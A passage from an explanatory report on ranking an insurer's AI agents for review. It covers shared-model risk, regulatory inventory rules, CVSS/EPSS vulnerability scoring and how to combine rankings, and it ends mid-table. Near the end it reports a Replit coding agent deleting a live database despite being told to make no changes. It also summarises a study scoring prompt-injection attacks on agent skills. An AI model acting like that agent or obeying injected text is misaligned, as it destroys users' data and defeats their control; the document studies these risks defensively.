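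Tool servers that look unrelated may also share code. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that servers written in Java overwhelmingly use the Spring framework, so one serious flaw in Spring could affect many of them. Adding every library to the agent graph would make it unreadable, but the insurer can keep a software bill of materials for each server and search those lists when someone announces a flaw. Most organizations could not run such a search for the Log4j flaw.

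### The model behind every agent

If all 400 of the insurer's workflows use the same base model, that model has the largest downstream set and will always rank first. Its rank doesn't help the insurer choose which agent to review next, because every agent depends on it equally. The same is true of the company network or the service that runs the agents. The insurer needs to review such components separately from the ranked agents, much as EU rules require financial firms to keep track of the technology suppliers they rely on. If 300 workflows used one model and 100 used another, the insurer could use the graph to rank the two models, but still couldn't use it to rank the 300 workflows.

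A shared model is most dangerous where one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the mail reader and the fraud flagger each miss 5% of forged letters. If their mistakes are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the forgeries will get past both. If they run on the same model and miss the same letters, 5% will get past both, which is 20 times as many. The actual rate is probably somewhere between, and the insurer can measure it by giving both agents the same set of forged letters and counting how many both miss.

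A supplier can also change the shared model under every agent at once by releasing a new version. Narayanan and Nagaraj would then suspend each affected agent until it passes its tests again, with no exceptions for the two highest tiers. At an insurer with one model, a single release could stop all 400 workflows at the same time. If the supplier keeps the old version available, the insurer can move a few workflows to the new one while the rest keep running.

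Agents bought from outside suppliers may depend on the same model without the insurer knowing. Cen and colleagues used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organizations involved in AI, and their data may show which model company a supplier works with. The map leaves out private deals, so the insurer should also ask each supplier which model its agent uses and record the answer in the inventory's model field. Until the supplier answers, the insurer should assume that an agent meant to check another agent uses the same model as the agent it checks.

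## What regulators require inventories to record and rank

So far, the insurer has chosen what to record about its agents and how to rank them. Many organizations have less freedom because regulators set rules or expectations for their inventories. Those rules mostly sort systems by consequence. Some also cover dependencies, though more often between companies or statistical models than between agents. None of the five below ranks systems by the access they have.

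| Rules | Who keeps the list | What goes on it | What sorts it | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers, and public authorities that use the systems | AI systems with sensitive uses | Intended use | Covered if the use is |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), EU | Financial firms | Contracts for technology services | Whether the service supports a critical function | Only through a supplier's contract |
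| Guidelines of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Financial institutions | Uses of AI | Impact, complexity and reliance | Covered |
| SR 26-2, US bank guidance | Mainly large banks | Quantitative models | Exposure and purpose | Left out |
| Rules of the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Federal agencies | Uses of AI | High-impact or not | Covered, though not by name |

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

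Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if its intended use is on a list that includes hiring, education, law enforcement, credit checks, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, are high-risk too. The Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent is high-risk if it has one of these uses.

The main duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system and sells it or uses it under their own name. The provider of a high-risk system must set up risk management, logging and human oversight, and enter most systems with listed uses in an EU database. Public authorities also register the high-risk systems they use, but private companies that only use such systems don't, so the database will not show which insurers have bought a given hiring agent. An insurer that builds its own hiring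 agent is the provider and has to register it.

The insurer could base its fixed list of high-consequence uses on the EU's list, but would need to add other uses. A version of the mail reader that sorts job applications would normally be high-risk under the Act. The denial recommender might not be, despite its top consequence rating, because the Act's insurance entry concerns assessing risks and setting prices for new policies.

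The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for safety components from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the reason was that the technical standards providers needed to show compliance were not ready. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), listed systems on the market before December 2027 have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing an agent's base model might count as a substantial modification, so the insurer should record the date of every model version change, even for agents that seem exempt today.

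The Act also lets a provider judge that a system with a listed use isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that providers should no longer have to register these systems. Cooley reports that lawmakers rejected the proposal and simplified the registration instead. The new form leaves out the provider's summary of its reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. Providers still have to document their assessment before release, and national authorities can ask to see it.

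A register lets an authority pick a few exempt systems and request their assessments. Without one, the authority never hears of these systems and can't check how providers judged their own products. The argument for ending registration was that it took providers time and money for systems that pose little risk. The insurer could keep a similar register of every agent that matched its list of high-consequence uses but got a lower rating, with the reason and the name of whoever agreed to it.

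The 2026 amendments mention agentic AI in a set of codes for organizations that want approval to certify AI systems, where it shares a code with other emerging technologies. The code describes what a certifier is competent to examine and does not affect whether an agent is high-risk.

### Supplier chains under DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts for technology services and to mark those that support a critical or important function, such as paying claims. For each function, the register also records the recovery time and recovery point objectives from business impact analysis.

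For services that support critical functions, the register includes the subcontractors behind the supplier. The direct supplier has rank 1, its subcontractor rank 2, and so on. Suppose the insurer buys its fraud flagger from a software company, which uses an AI laboratory's model, which runs on a cloud company's computers. These three suppliers would have ranks 1, 2 and 3. If the claims payer's supplier uses the same laboratory, a search of the register should show that both agents depend on it.

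A firm needs stricter contract terms and an exit plan for services that support critical functions. Supervisors collect the registers and use them to identify suppliers that much of the financial sector relies on.

The register is a good source for the supplier part of a dependency graph, but it lists contracts rather than agents, so 300 workflows that use one model under one contract may share a single entry. It also omits links between agents inside the company, such as those from the mail reader to the three claims agents.

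### Singapore's three criteria

MAS, Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Benicia Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the rules, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, confirms that this includes AI agents. Institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management from 7 October 2027, and have another year to meet those on staff capabilities and on controls over AI from development to retirement.

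The draft that MAS consulted on in November 2025 called for accurate, up-to-date inventories of AI, as Felicia Tan reported in *MAS consults on guidelines for AI risk management*. It also set out impact, complexity and reliance as the criteria for rating each use, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). Uses with higher ratings need stronger controls.

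Impact corresponds to the consequence ranking. The consequence ranking leaves out complexity, which matters because people are more likely to miss a fault in a system they don't understand. Reliance could raise the rank of the mail reader, since the insurer can't easily handle claim letters without it. But an owner who considers only the mail reader's own task, and forgets the three agents that act on its records, may rate reliance low too.

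None of the three criteria directly addresses what an agent can do. MAS may address this more directly in 2027, when it plans to consult on further guidance for agentic AI. An existing framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), covers how agents' actions are authorized, when a person has to step in, and what to record about important decisions. To apply it, an institution would need to know an agent's permissions. Before the guidelines came out, Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS had not committed to making SAFR mandatory.

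### Materiality in US bank guidance

Banks have long kept inventories of the statistical models they use to approve loans or estimate losses. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced guidance from 2011 on these models with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

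The guidance bases a model's materiality on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can often measure it in money, for example by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. If a bank uses the same type of model for $5 billion of mortgages and for $20 million of car loans, the mortgage model has 250 times the exposure, so it would normally be more material. But a model with low exposure can also be material if the bank needs it to meet a regulatory requirement.

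Material models warrant more rigorous oversight. For a model it considers immaterial, a bank may do little more than list it, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material. Banks also consider a model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. A single "high-risk" label would combine how much a model matters (its materiality) with how likely it is to be wrong (its inherent risk).

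SR 26-2 also calls for banks to assess risk in aggregate, including dependencies among models and their reliance on the same data, assumptions or methods. Ten small models may each be immaterial, but if they all use the same forecast of house prices, one bad forecast will make all ten wrong. The same reasoning applies to agents that share a base model. Of the five sets of rules, SR 26-2 comes closest to ranking by dependency within an organization, but it gives no formula, so each bank has to work out its own.

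SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to use their general risk management practices to decide which controls these systems need. As a result, a conventional model that scores payments for fraud belongs in a bank's model inventory, but an agent that reads the score and blocks a customer's account may not. Many agents would fit poorly even without the exclusion, because the guidance defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates, which an agent that resets passwords, for example, doesn't produce.

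The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors won't criticize a bank for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is more useful to the insurer as a method than as a rule. The insurer could record the yearly value of the claims each agent handles as a measure of exposure, which would help distinguish agents with the same consequence rating.

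### The US federal inventory

Most of these rules are too new, or the inventories too private, for outsiders to see whether organizations label their systems well. The US federal government is a rare exception because it publishes most of its inventory.

OMB, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set the current rules in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires agencies to list each AI use case, meaning a specific scenario in which they use AI for their work. The list must include planned, trial, active and recently retired uses, whether the agency built the AI or bought it. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and so is most research, basic or applied. The guidance doesn't mention AI agents, but a job done by one would count as a use case.

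Agencies also mark which uses are high-impact. Under the memorandum, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The agency must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and let affected people appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of the reasons.

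The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses. Agencies marked 445 of them (12%) as high-impact. They placed another 110, about one for every four marked high-impact, in a new class for uses that the rules presume to be high-impact but that the agency decided were not.

The label narrows the list a great deal but doesn't rank the 445 that remain. Reviewing them all at the insurer's 16 hours each would take 7,120 hours. The Department of Veterans Affairs has most of them, so it would need a second criterion to decide where to start.

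### The dispute over "principal basis"

Agencies often justified putting a use in the new class by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes two critics of this test. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher who analyzed the inventory, considers it "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write AI policy in the Biden White House, argues it makes little technical sense, because high-impact AI usually informs a person who makes the final decision. It can be very hard to tell whether the AI or the person's own judgment is the principal basis. Friedler thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

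Friedler's question would get more consistent answers, but it would also cover far more systems. For example, a tool that finds an applicant's file is part of the process even if it doesn't influence the outcome. OMB's test is meant to exclude such tools.

The denial recommender shows how the test can fail. Suppose a federal agency used it on benefit claims and had an employee sign off on each recommendation. The agency could say that the employee's judgment was the principal basis and leave the label off. But if employees accept 98 of every 100 recommendations without opening the file, the agent is making nearly all the decisions. Yan's supervision experiment gives reason to doubt that employees always exercise much judgment when they sign off.

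An agency could make the test more objective by recording how often employees open the evidence and how often they depart from the advice. It could also plant some wrong recommendations and count how many of them employees catch, since a low rate of disagreement may only mean that the advice is good.

### Labels that disappeared near the deadline

Around the April 2026 deadline, several agencies changed their inventories, in some cases adding detail and in some cases removing the high-impact label, according to FedScoop. An agency that removes the label from a use no longer has to apply the required practices to it. The agency also no longer has to answer nine questions, on topics such as testing, monitoring and appeals, that the inventory asks only about deployed high-impact uses.

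The timing suggests that the deadline influenced the changes, but it doesn't show that agencies were avoiding the rules. Some may have put off a careful assessment until the deadline and then found that their first label was wrong. NASA, for example, initially identified three uses as potentially high-impact but says it determined, after a thorough assessment, that they did not meet the criteria. It now has one high-impact use.

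An outsider could investigate by comparing the inventory before and after the deadline, but only if each use keeps the same identification number. Wirtschafter found that not every agency maintains these numbers. The insurer can avoid the problem by never reusing an agent's number and by keeping the old rating on record whenever someone changes it. It could also require the person who countersigns ratings to approve any reduction made shortly before a review is due.

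The share of uses labelled high-impact also varies in ways that are hard to explain from the outside. The Department of Health and Human Services has the largest inventory of any agency but labels very few of its uses high-impact, despite its role in public health. Across the government, the share fell from roughly 16% in 2024 to 12% in 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 2024 inventory used separate labels for effects on rights and on safety, with different criteria.

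### How much the inventory really grew

The number of listed uses depends heavily on how agencies report them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined an earlier round of inventories in December 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 of the 20 agencies that had listed uses. Some entries lacked required facts, such as the system's stage of development.

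NASA's entries in the federal inventory rose from 18 in 2024 to 425 in 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's strategy and actual use had not changed much. NASA had begun including research and development uses it previously left out, partly because the reporting requirements had changed. The added uses were enough to make science the most common category in the inventory.

Growth rates for the inventory also differ because there are two totals for 2024. OMB first published a count of 1,757 uses and later updated it to 2,133. The 2025 total of 3,611 is 106% higher than the first count and 69% higher than the second. The second comparison is fairer because it uses the more complete list. Leaving NASA out of both years gives

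(3,611 − 425) / (2,133 − 18) = 3,186 / 2,115 = 1.51,

or growth of 51%. Even that figure may include other changes in reporting. The Department of Energy's inventory grew by 330% in 2025, after earlier swings that were partly due to confusion over which research to count.

Of the 3,611 entries, about 9% are retired and most of the rest are planned or on trial, so the total overstates the number of systems in operation. Similarly, if a risk team at the insurer reported that its inventory had grown from 300 workflows to 400, managers might conclude that staff had built 100 new agents when the team had only searched more places. Recording both the date an agent went into operation and the date someone added it to the inventory would distinguish new agents from newly found ones.

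### What the federal fields leave out

The 2025 inventory has 32 possible fields, of which 23 are general and nine cover risk management. They describe a system's purpose, benefits and data in some detail but include little of what a reviewer needs for the other two rankings.

| Ranking | What a reviewer needs | Closest federal fields |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | The worst failure and the people affected | High-impact label; potential impacts, for deployed high-impact uses only |
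| Privilege | Credentials, and the operations they permit | Whether the use involves personal data; the system's security authorization |
| Dependency | What the system relies on, and what relies on it | The supplier's name |

The best lead is the security authorization, an official's formal approval to operate a system. The inventory gives the name of the system it covers, which an auditor inside the agency could use to find the security file, and that file may describe the system's access. The inventory has no field for whether an AI system can change records or only read them, or for how much it does without a person's approval. It also has no field for whether another system uses the AI system's outputs, though the free-text description of those outputs might mention it.

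Inventories can reveal even less about common commercial products. OMB lists 20 widespread uses that an agency can report collectively, with one entry for many offices, unless a use is high-impact. Most are harmless, such as transcribing meetings or planning travel routes, but the list also includes generating code, managing help desk tickets and implementing security controls. A federal version of the insurer's IT support agent could fall under one of the last two if the agency had bought it as a standard product. An agent with administrator rights over a staff directory would then share an entry with tools that only sort requests, and readers of the inventory could not tell them apart.

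OMB has a reasonable case for grouping these uses, because separate entries for every office's meeting transcripts would make the important entries hard to find. It could still avoid most of those separate entries if it allowed collective entries only for systems that can't change accounts, permissions or running software. Fields for credentials, autonomy level and dependent systems would supply most of the information still missing. Agencies would probably have to leave these fields out of the public version, since a list of agents with administrator rights would help attackers choose targets.

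## How well triage rankings find the real problems

Extra fields would let agencies and companies rank their systems in more ways, but they wouldn't show whether a ranking puts the faulty systems near the top. To find out, someone has to rank the items, wait, and count how many of the real problems ranked high. Software security has the most data of this kind, and researchers there can compare scores for hundreds of thousands of flaws with records of actual attacks.

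### Coverage, efficiency and effort

Three figures describe how well a triage rule performed:

- **Effort** is the share of all items that the rule selects.
- **Coverage** is the share of the truly problematic items that it selects.
- **Efficiency** is the share of the selected items that turn out to be problematic.

Suppose again that 20 of the insurer's 400 workflows have a serious fault, and that the top 100 in its ranking include 12 of them. The effort is 100 / 400 = 25%, the coverage is 12 / 20 = 60% and the efficiency is 12 / 100 = 12%. A random choice of 100 workflows would average 25% coverage and 5% efficiency, so the ranking finds 2.4 times as many faulty workflows as a random choice would on average.

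An efficiency of 12% is better than it may look, because there are only 20 faults to find in 100 reviews here, which limits even a perfect ranking to 20%. Efficiency depends heavily on how common the problem is, so a figure from one field is a poor guide to efficiency in another.

A stricter rule might select only 20 workflows and find eight of the faulty ones. Its efficiency would be 40%, but so would its coverage, and it would miss 12 faults instead of eight. The insurer can do 100 reviews, so it should compare how many faults each rule finds in 100 reviews. The rule that finds more has both higher coverage and higher efficiency.

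### What a severity score predicts

Publicly known software flaws get an entry in a shared list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Most also get a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Most people use the base score, which reflects how an attacker could reach the flaw and how much an attack could harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. US agencies rate the same three kinds of harm under FIPS 199. The base score therefore measures how bad an attack could be, and it doesn't rise when someone publishes working attack code.

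A simple rule is to fix every flaw with a score of 7 or more. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, tested it on the flaws known on 1 December 2022, using records of attempted attacks over the next 30 days. The rule selected 58.1% of all published flaws and covered 82.1% of those that attackers tried to exploit, which is only 1.4 times the coverage expected from a random selection of the same size. Raising the cut-off to 9.1 reduced the selection to about 15% of published flaws, but coverage fell to 33.5%, and attackers tried to exploit only 6.1% of the selected flaws.

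### How EPSS estimates likelihood

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A group of security practitioners and researchers at FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, oversees it. Jacobs and colleagues describe how version 3 works:

1. Sensors at several security organizations record which flaws attackers try to exploit each day. The data covered 12,243 flaws over six and a half years.
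2. The system collects 1,477 facts about every published flaw, including its age, the software's vendor, its CVSS ratings, mentions on social media and whether attack code is public.
3. A model made of many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, learns which combinations of facts tend to precede attacks.
4. The model gives every flaw a new probability each day.

A flaw published on 19 December 2025 shows how EPSS and CVSS scores can diverge. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, found that its EPSS probability rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% after 30 days. Over the same period its CVSS score fell from 9.9 to 8.8, because Martinuz and Ceravolo gave priority to a rating that the US government's vulnerability database had since added. In March 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its catalog of those known to have been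 exploited by attackers.

The table compares the two systems, using 2022 results from Jacobs and colleagues and 2025 results from Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*.

| Date | Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | CVSS of 9.1 or more | About 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| December 2022 | EPSS version 3, at the same effort | About 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| December 2022 | EPSS version 3, probability of 36% or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
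| 2025 | CVSS of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| 2025 | EPSS version 4, at similar coverage | 6% | About 75% | 47% |

Version 5 came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a single ranking score instead of these three measures. On data from May 2026, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.025.

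These results come from the people who build EPSS, and Empirical Security sells services based on it. The outcome measure also favors the model, because it counts attempted attacks even if they failed or the target didn't have the flaw. Jacobs and colleagues add that the sensors mostly detect attacks that arrive over a network.

### A harder test

Martinuz and Ceravolo, at the University of Milan, gave EPSS a harder test. They took flaws published between March and December 2025, reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after publication, and used each system to select 5% of the list. They then counted how many of the selected flaws CISA added to its catalog over the next 180 days. They repeated the test for flaws published in the first quarter of 2026.

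| Flaws published | Selected by each system | Later added to the catalog | Found by EPSS | Found by CVSS | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

EPSS clearly did better in the first period, but its coverage was 40%, far below the developers' figures. Some of the gap comes from the test's design, because new flaws have little history for a model to learn from, the test excluded any that CISA had already listed, and the catalog includes far fewer flaws than the sensors detect. The second period has too few cases to show which system is better. Even together, the two systems missed more than half of the flaws in each period, so a team that relied only on either list would have been unprepared for most of these attacks.

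Another reason for caution is that the same EPSS cut-off produced different results in two studies. When Jacobs and colleagues selected flaws with an EPSS probability of at least 8.8%, they selected 7.3% of the flaws and caught 82% of the exploited ones. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) cites a study of 28,377 flaws in which that cut-off caught only 48.89% of the exploited ones.

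Ties caused much of the trouble for CVSS. In the 2025 list, 3,743 flaws had a score of exactly 9.8, but only 1,678 places were left for them. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled these places with the flaws published earliest. Other choices could have raised the CVSS result from five to nine or lowered it to three. The insurer's consequence ratings run from 1 to 5, so they will produce even larger ties. The insurer should write down a rule for breaking ties in advance.

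### More flaws than anyone can fix

KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 security flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. Another source had counted 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

The number of newly exploited flaws has grown much more slowly than the number published. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, identified 495 flaws first seen exploited in the first half of 2026. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. The 495 equal 1.4% of the flaws published in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

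The 1.4% is a ratio of two separate counts, because some of the 495 flaws were published in earlier years. Other definitions give different shares, but all are small. VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers had exploited 1% of the flaws published in 2025 by the end of that year. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that sensors have detected attacks on about 6% of flaws at any time.

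Jacobs and colleagues cite data published in 2022 from hundreds of companies, in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws per month and a quarter of companies fixed less than 6.6%. If a company's open flaws resembled the full published list, fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more would take the median company almost four months (58.1 / 15.5 = 3.7). Fixing the flaws above the 8.8% EPSS cut-off would take about two weeks, and in the developers' test those flaws included as many of the exploited ones as the CVSS group did.

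New flaws keep arriving in the meantime. If a company gets 100 a month and fixes 15.5% of its open flaws each month, its backlog will level off at about 100 / 0.155 = 645. If arrivals double and the share it fixes stays the same, the backlog eventually doubles too. The insurer could face a similar problem if its reviews find 12 faulty workflows but the owners have time to repair only three.

### A likelihood signal for agents

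None of the insurer's three rankings measures how likely an agent is to go wrong, a weakness they share with CVSS. Ranking by severity alone wastes effort on items that could do great damage but are unlikely to.

Likelihood isn't enough by itself either. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* that EPSS does not estimate an attack's impact or account for a company's own safeguards. A flaw that attackers use constantly can wait if it affects only an isolated test machine. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to combine exploitation data with each system's exposure and importance to the business.

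Exposure to text from outsiders is an obvious signal for agents because it makes prompt injection possible, but it may not narrow the list much. The closest equivalent in software is a flaw that an attacker can use without an account. In the 2022 data, selecting every such flaw covered 88.1% of the exploited flaws but also meant selecting 70% of the published list. Many of an insurer's agents read letters, emails or documents from customers, so exposure alone could flag a similar share of the insurer's agents.

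Past errors would probably be a more selective signal. CISA's catalog offers a comparison because it lists software flaws that have already been exploited. In December 2022 it contained 0.5% of all flaws, and 53.2% of those came under attack again within 30 days. But it covered only 5.9% of the flaws under attack that month. The insurer should therefore review an agent soon after a serious mistake, without assuming that agents with no known errors are safe. Complaints, successful appeals and corrections by employees can reveal past errors.

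A recent change to an agent matters because it makes earlier evidence less reliable. Auditors need only the inventory's fields for model version and last review to find agents whose model has changed since their review, though software suppliers may change a tool without announcing it.

Weak logging hides an agent's past errors, though it does not make the agent more likely to fail. If an agent has no recorded mistakes, it may have made none, or nobody may have kept records. The insurer can apply its rule for blank fields and assume the worst plausible error history until someone checks.

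Public data on attacks can improve the ranking a little. Garrity lists 28 known exploited flaws in AI products, including tools for building and running agents. Attackers used two flaws in one of these tools, LangFlow, to get into systems and steal credentials. If the inventory records which platform each agent runs on, the insurer can move the affected agents up the list when a report of such attacks appears.

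Nobody could build an agent version of EPSS from one company's records. EPSS deals with software flaws that each exist in thousands of companies, so an attack on one company is evidence about the risk to the others. The insurer's denial recommender exists only at the insurer, because its instructions, tools and data are specific to it. Twenty faults among 400 workflows are also far too few to train a model with hundreds of variables, so for now the insurer has to choose its signals by judgment.

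### What tests on agents have measured

*STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether information about the situation improves on a fixed score. The researchers built 3,000 records, each describing an agent about to use a skill. A record contains the user's request, the skill's permissions, and what has happened so far, including whether earlier information came from an untrusted source. A label marks each proposed use as one to allow, refer to a person or block.

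The researchers compared three scores. The first was fixed and based only on the skill's permissions, description and origin, the second was also based on the request and the context, and the third combined the other two. They used two test sets of 450 records. One mixed harmless requests with several kinds of attack, and the other contained only prompt injections, which did not appear in the training data.

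The table gives the efficiency of each method when it selects the 10% of records it considers most dangerous.

| Method | Mixed requests | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17% | 36% |
| Fixed capability score | 21% | 8% |
| Score based on request and context | 18% | 53% |
| Both combined | 20% | 56% |

On the mixed set, no method did much better than chance. On the prompt injections, the fixed capability score did far worse than chance, while the methods that used the context did clearly better, plausibly because a skill that sends email is harmless or dangerous depending on who prompted its use. Not every fixed score fails this badly, since another fixed method, an open-source scanner, reached 42%. Even the combined method found only 15% of the high-risk prompt injections, though no method could have found more than 27% with so few selections.

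Zhang and colleagues conclude that context should supplement fixed screening. The study has two limits for triage. It ranks single uses of a skill while an agent is running, but the insurer must rank whole agents before a review. The researchers also constructed the records, partly by having a language model write variations, so the labels reflect their judgment of danger rather than observed harm. The insurer could run a similar scorer over its logs and count how often each agent comes close to a high-risk action. That count might serve as a likelihood signal, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

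Studies of whole agents have not compared their rankings with later incidents. AgentRiskBOM's check compared two formulas with each other, and the simulation of 17 financial agents confirmed that the software follows its rule. *STARS* doesn't compare a ranking of agents with later incidents either. The case for ranking agents by consequence, privilege or dependency therefore rests on reasoning and on an analogy with software flaws. Part of the difficulty is that the correct answers for a deployed system may arrive late or never, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out.

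Obsidian Security's *800+ risky agents per organization. Here are three steps to secure them* reports that 38% of the agents it observed carry medium or high risk. Without knowing how many of those agents later caused harm, nobody can calculate how efficiently the label identifies real problems.

### Three incidents

Actual incidents offer another way to compare the rankings, though a weaker one.

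In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of an app that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin posted that he had told the agent to make no further changes.

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, Salesloft's chat agent for sales websites. Google's security researchers reported that the attackers exported data from many customers' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and access keys.

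In April 2026, a breach came to light at Vercel, a web hosting company. The attackers had entered through Context.ai, a connected AI tool. According to Obsidian's timeline, malware on a developer's laptop in February led to stolen cloud access in March and then to stolen OAuth tokens. The breach went undetected for more than eight weeks.

The table gives a plausible rank for each agent or tool, had the company using it applied the insurer's methods beforehand.

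| Case | Consequence, by intended job | Privilege | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Low for a trial app | High, as it could delete a live database | Low |
| Drift | Low for a website chat agent | Middling, unless the score includes data sensitivity | Low for a customer, high for Salesloft |
| Context.ai | Probably low for an office tool | High if someone had recorded broad access, otherwise unknown | Low |

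Privilege does best, but by a smaller margin than the table suggests. Under the insurer's weights, permission to read and write in one system is worth 3 points, so Drift would have scored less than the claims payer, which has 4. The damage in the Drift case came from reading sensitive data, which is the least serious kind of access under those weights. In the Replit case, a reviewer who accepted Lemkin's instruction as a safeguard would have scored the agent too low. The Context.ai connection could have been missing from the inventory. Obsidian, which sells software for finding agents, blames part of the delay on unclear information about what was running and what it could reach.

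Ranking by dependency would have been most useful at the suppliers. A customer's own dependency graph shows nothing downstream of a website chat agent. At Salesloft, hundreds of customers depended on the same store of tokens, so a dependency ranking would have placed that store at or near the top.

Anyone explaining an incident afterwards already knows which facts mattered and can easily pick a ranking that fits. The three cases also provide no measure of efficiency, because they leave out the harmless tools a rule would flag. A privilege rule that flagged all three tools along with 150 harmless ones would be much less useful than it looks here. Famous incidents also tend to favor ranking by privilege over ranking by consequence, because thefts and deletions make news while an agent that wrongly denies claims may go unnoticed for years.

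### Testing the insurer's own ranking

The insurer can avoid hindsight bias by saving a dated copy of its ranking and the facts behind it before each round of reviews. It can later compare that copy with the faults and incidents discovered since. Martinuz and Ceravolo had to reconstruct old scores from archives to make this kind of comparison for software flaws.

Reviewing only the top of the list would still leave a gap, since the insurer would never learn what the ranking missed. It can fill this gap by choosing some reviews at random. Suppose it spends 80 of its 100 reviews on the highest-ranked workflows and finds ten faults. It picks the other 20 at random from the remaining 320 workflows and finds one. The estimated number of faults outside the top 80 is then

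320 × 1 / 20 = 16,

and the estimated coverage of the top 80 is 10 / (10 + 16) = 38%. The true coverage in this example is 50%, because the insurer has 20 faulty workflows in all.

An estimate based on one fault is very rough. The 95% range for the number of faults outside the top 80 runs from one to about 80. If the insurer repeated the exercise for five years and found five faults in 100 random reviews, the range would narrow to about 5 to 36, provided the ranking and the workflows hadn't changed much. In the one-year example, reviewing the next 20 workflows in the ranking would have found two faults, one more than the 20 random reviews found.

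## Combining the three rankings

The insurer has time for two reviews, but the top two agents in each of its three rankings make six different agents. The denial recommender and the claims payer rank highest by consequence, the IT support agent and the meeting assistant by privilege, and the mail reader and the fraud flagger by dependency. Only the copywriter is outside the top two in every ranking, so the insurer still needs a way to choose two of the other six.

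Scores for software flaws are about as inconsistent. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* compared the top 100 flaws under four scoring systems and found only five on all four lists. It warns against averaging such scores, because each measures something different and an average may amplify the noise.

### Adding the scores

*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) gives a weighted sum of a software flaw's CVSS severity, its EPSS probability of attack and a number for how urgently it needs fixing. As written, the formula mixes a severity from 0 to 10 with a probability from 0 to 1, so with equal weights, a certain attack adds only as much to the total as one point of severity.

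The insurer can avoid this by dividing each score by the highest one on its list. For dependency it should use the number of downstream agents, because consequence-weighted reach already includes the consequence ratings and would count them twice. The IT support agent then gets

2/5 + 9/9 + 0/3 = 1.40.

The table gives the totals with equal weights, and then with one weight raised from 1 to 1.2 and the other two lowered to 0.9.

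| Agent | Equal weights | More on consequence | More on privilege | More on dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
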